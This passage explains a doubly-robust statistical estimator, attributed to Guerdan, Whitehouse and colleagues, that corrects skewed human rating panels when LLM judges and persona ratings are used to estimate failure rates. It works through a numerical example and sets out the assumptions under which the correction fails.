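In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues add a second correction for the skewed sample. Their method first trains a program to predict human ratings from the rater's traits, the conversation and a persona rating. It then trains another to calculate weights, which give more influence to the kinds of raters and conversations that the sample under-represents. The estimate combines them:

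F = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ aⱼ (yⱼ − mⱼ)

The first sum averages the predicted ratings, m, over N cases that represent the whole group. The second sum covers the n human ratings, where yⱼ is the rating (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), mⱼ is the prediction and aⱼ is the weight. The method splits the human ratings into parts and predicts the ratings in each part from the other parts, to keep the predictions from looking more accurate than they are.

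In the earlier panel, 80% of the raters from the language group were under 35, compared with 40% of the whole group. The failure rate was 9% for younger raters and 19% for older ones, so the panel's raw average was 11% instead of 15%. The correct weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for younger raters and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for older ones.

Now suppose the predictions are right for younger members but too low for older members, at 13%, perhaps because the persona ratings miss some failures. The average prediction for the group is 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 13% = 11.4%. Older raters report failures 6 points more often than predicted. They are a fifth of the sample and have a weight of 3, so the second sum adds 0.2 × 3 × 6 = 3.6 points, which brings the estimate to the true 15%.

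If the predictions are right, the differences in the second sum average zero for each age group, so the estimate is 15% even with the wrong weights. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it still works if either the predictions or the weights are wrong, but it fails if both are. For example, with the poor predictions and a weight of 1 for everyone, the estimate would be 12.6%.

If the weights are right, poor persona ratings therefore make the result less precise but do not bias it. In practice both programs are imperfect, and the mathematical guarantee holds for large samples when at least one program is good enough. Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on two real collections of ratings with deliberately skewed samples. Its confidence intervals stayed reliable under stronger skew than those of existing methods. Averages of persona ratings alone, or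 of the skewed human ratings alone, did not give reliable intervals.

The method also requires the N cases to reflect the real mix of members and conversations, which evaluators often don't know for hard-to-reach groups. The raters must include every kind of member.

The most demanding condition, which also applies to post-stratification, is that raters in the sample must give the same ratings, on average, as people outside it who have the same recorded traits and see the same conversations. If the older members who join panels report failures only 11% of the time, as in the earlier example, the predictions will reproduce that rate and the weights will count it three times. The estimate will be 10.2%, no better than with post-stratification. More persona ratings would not correct it, because the only human ratings available to check them come from the same panel.
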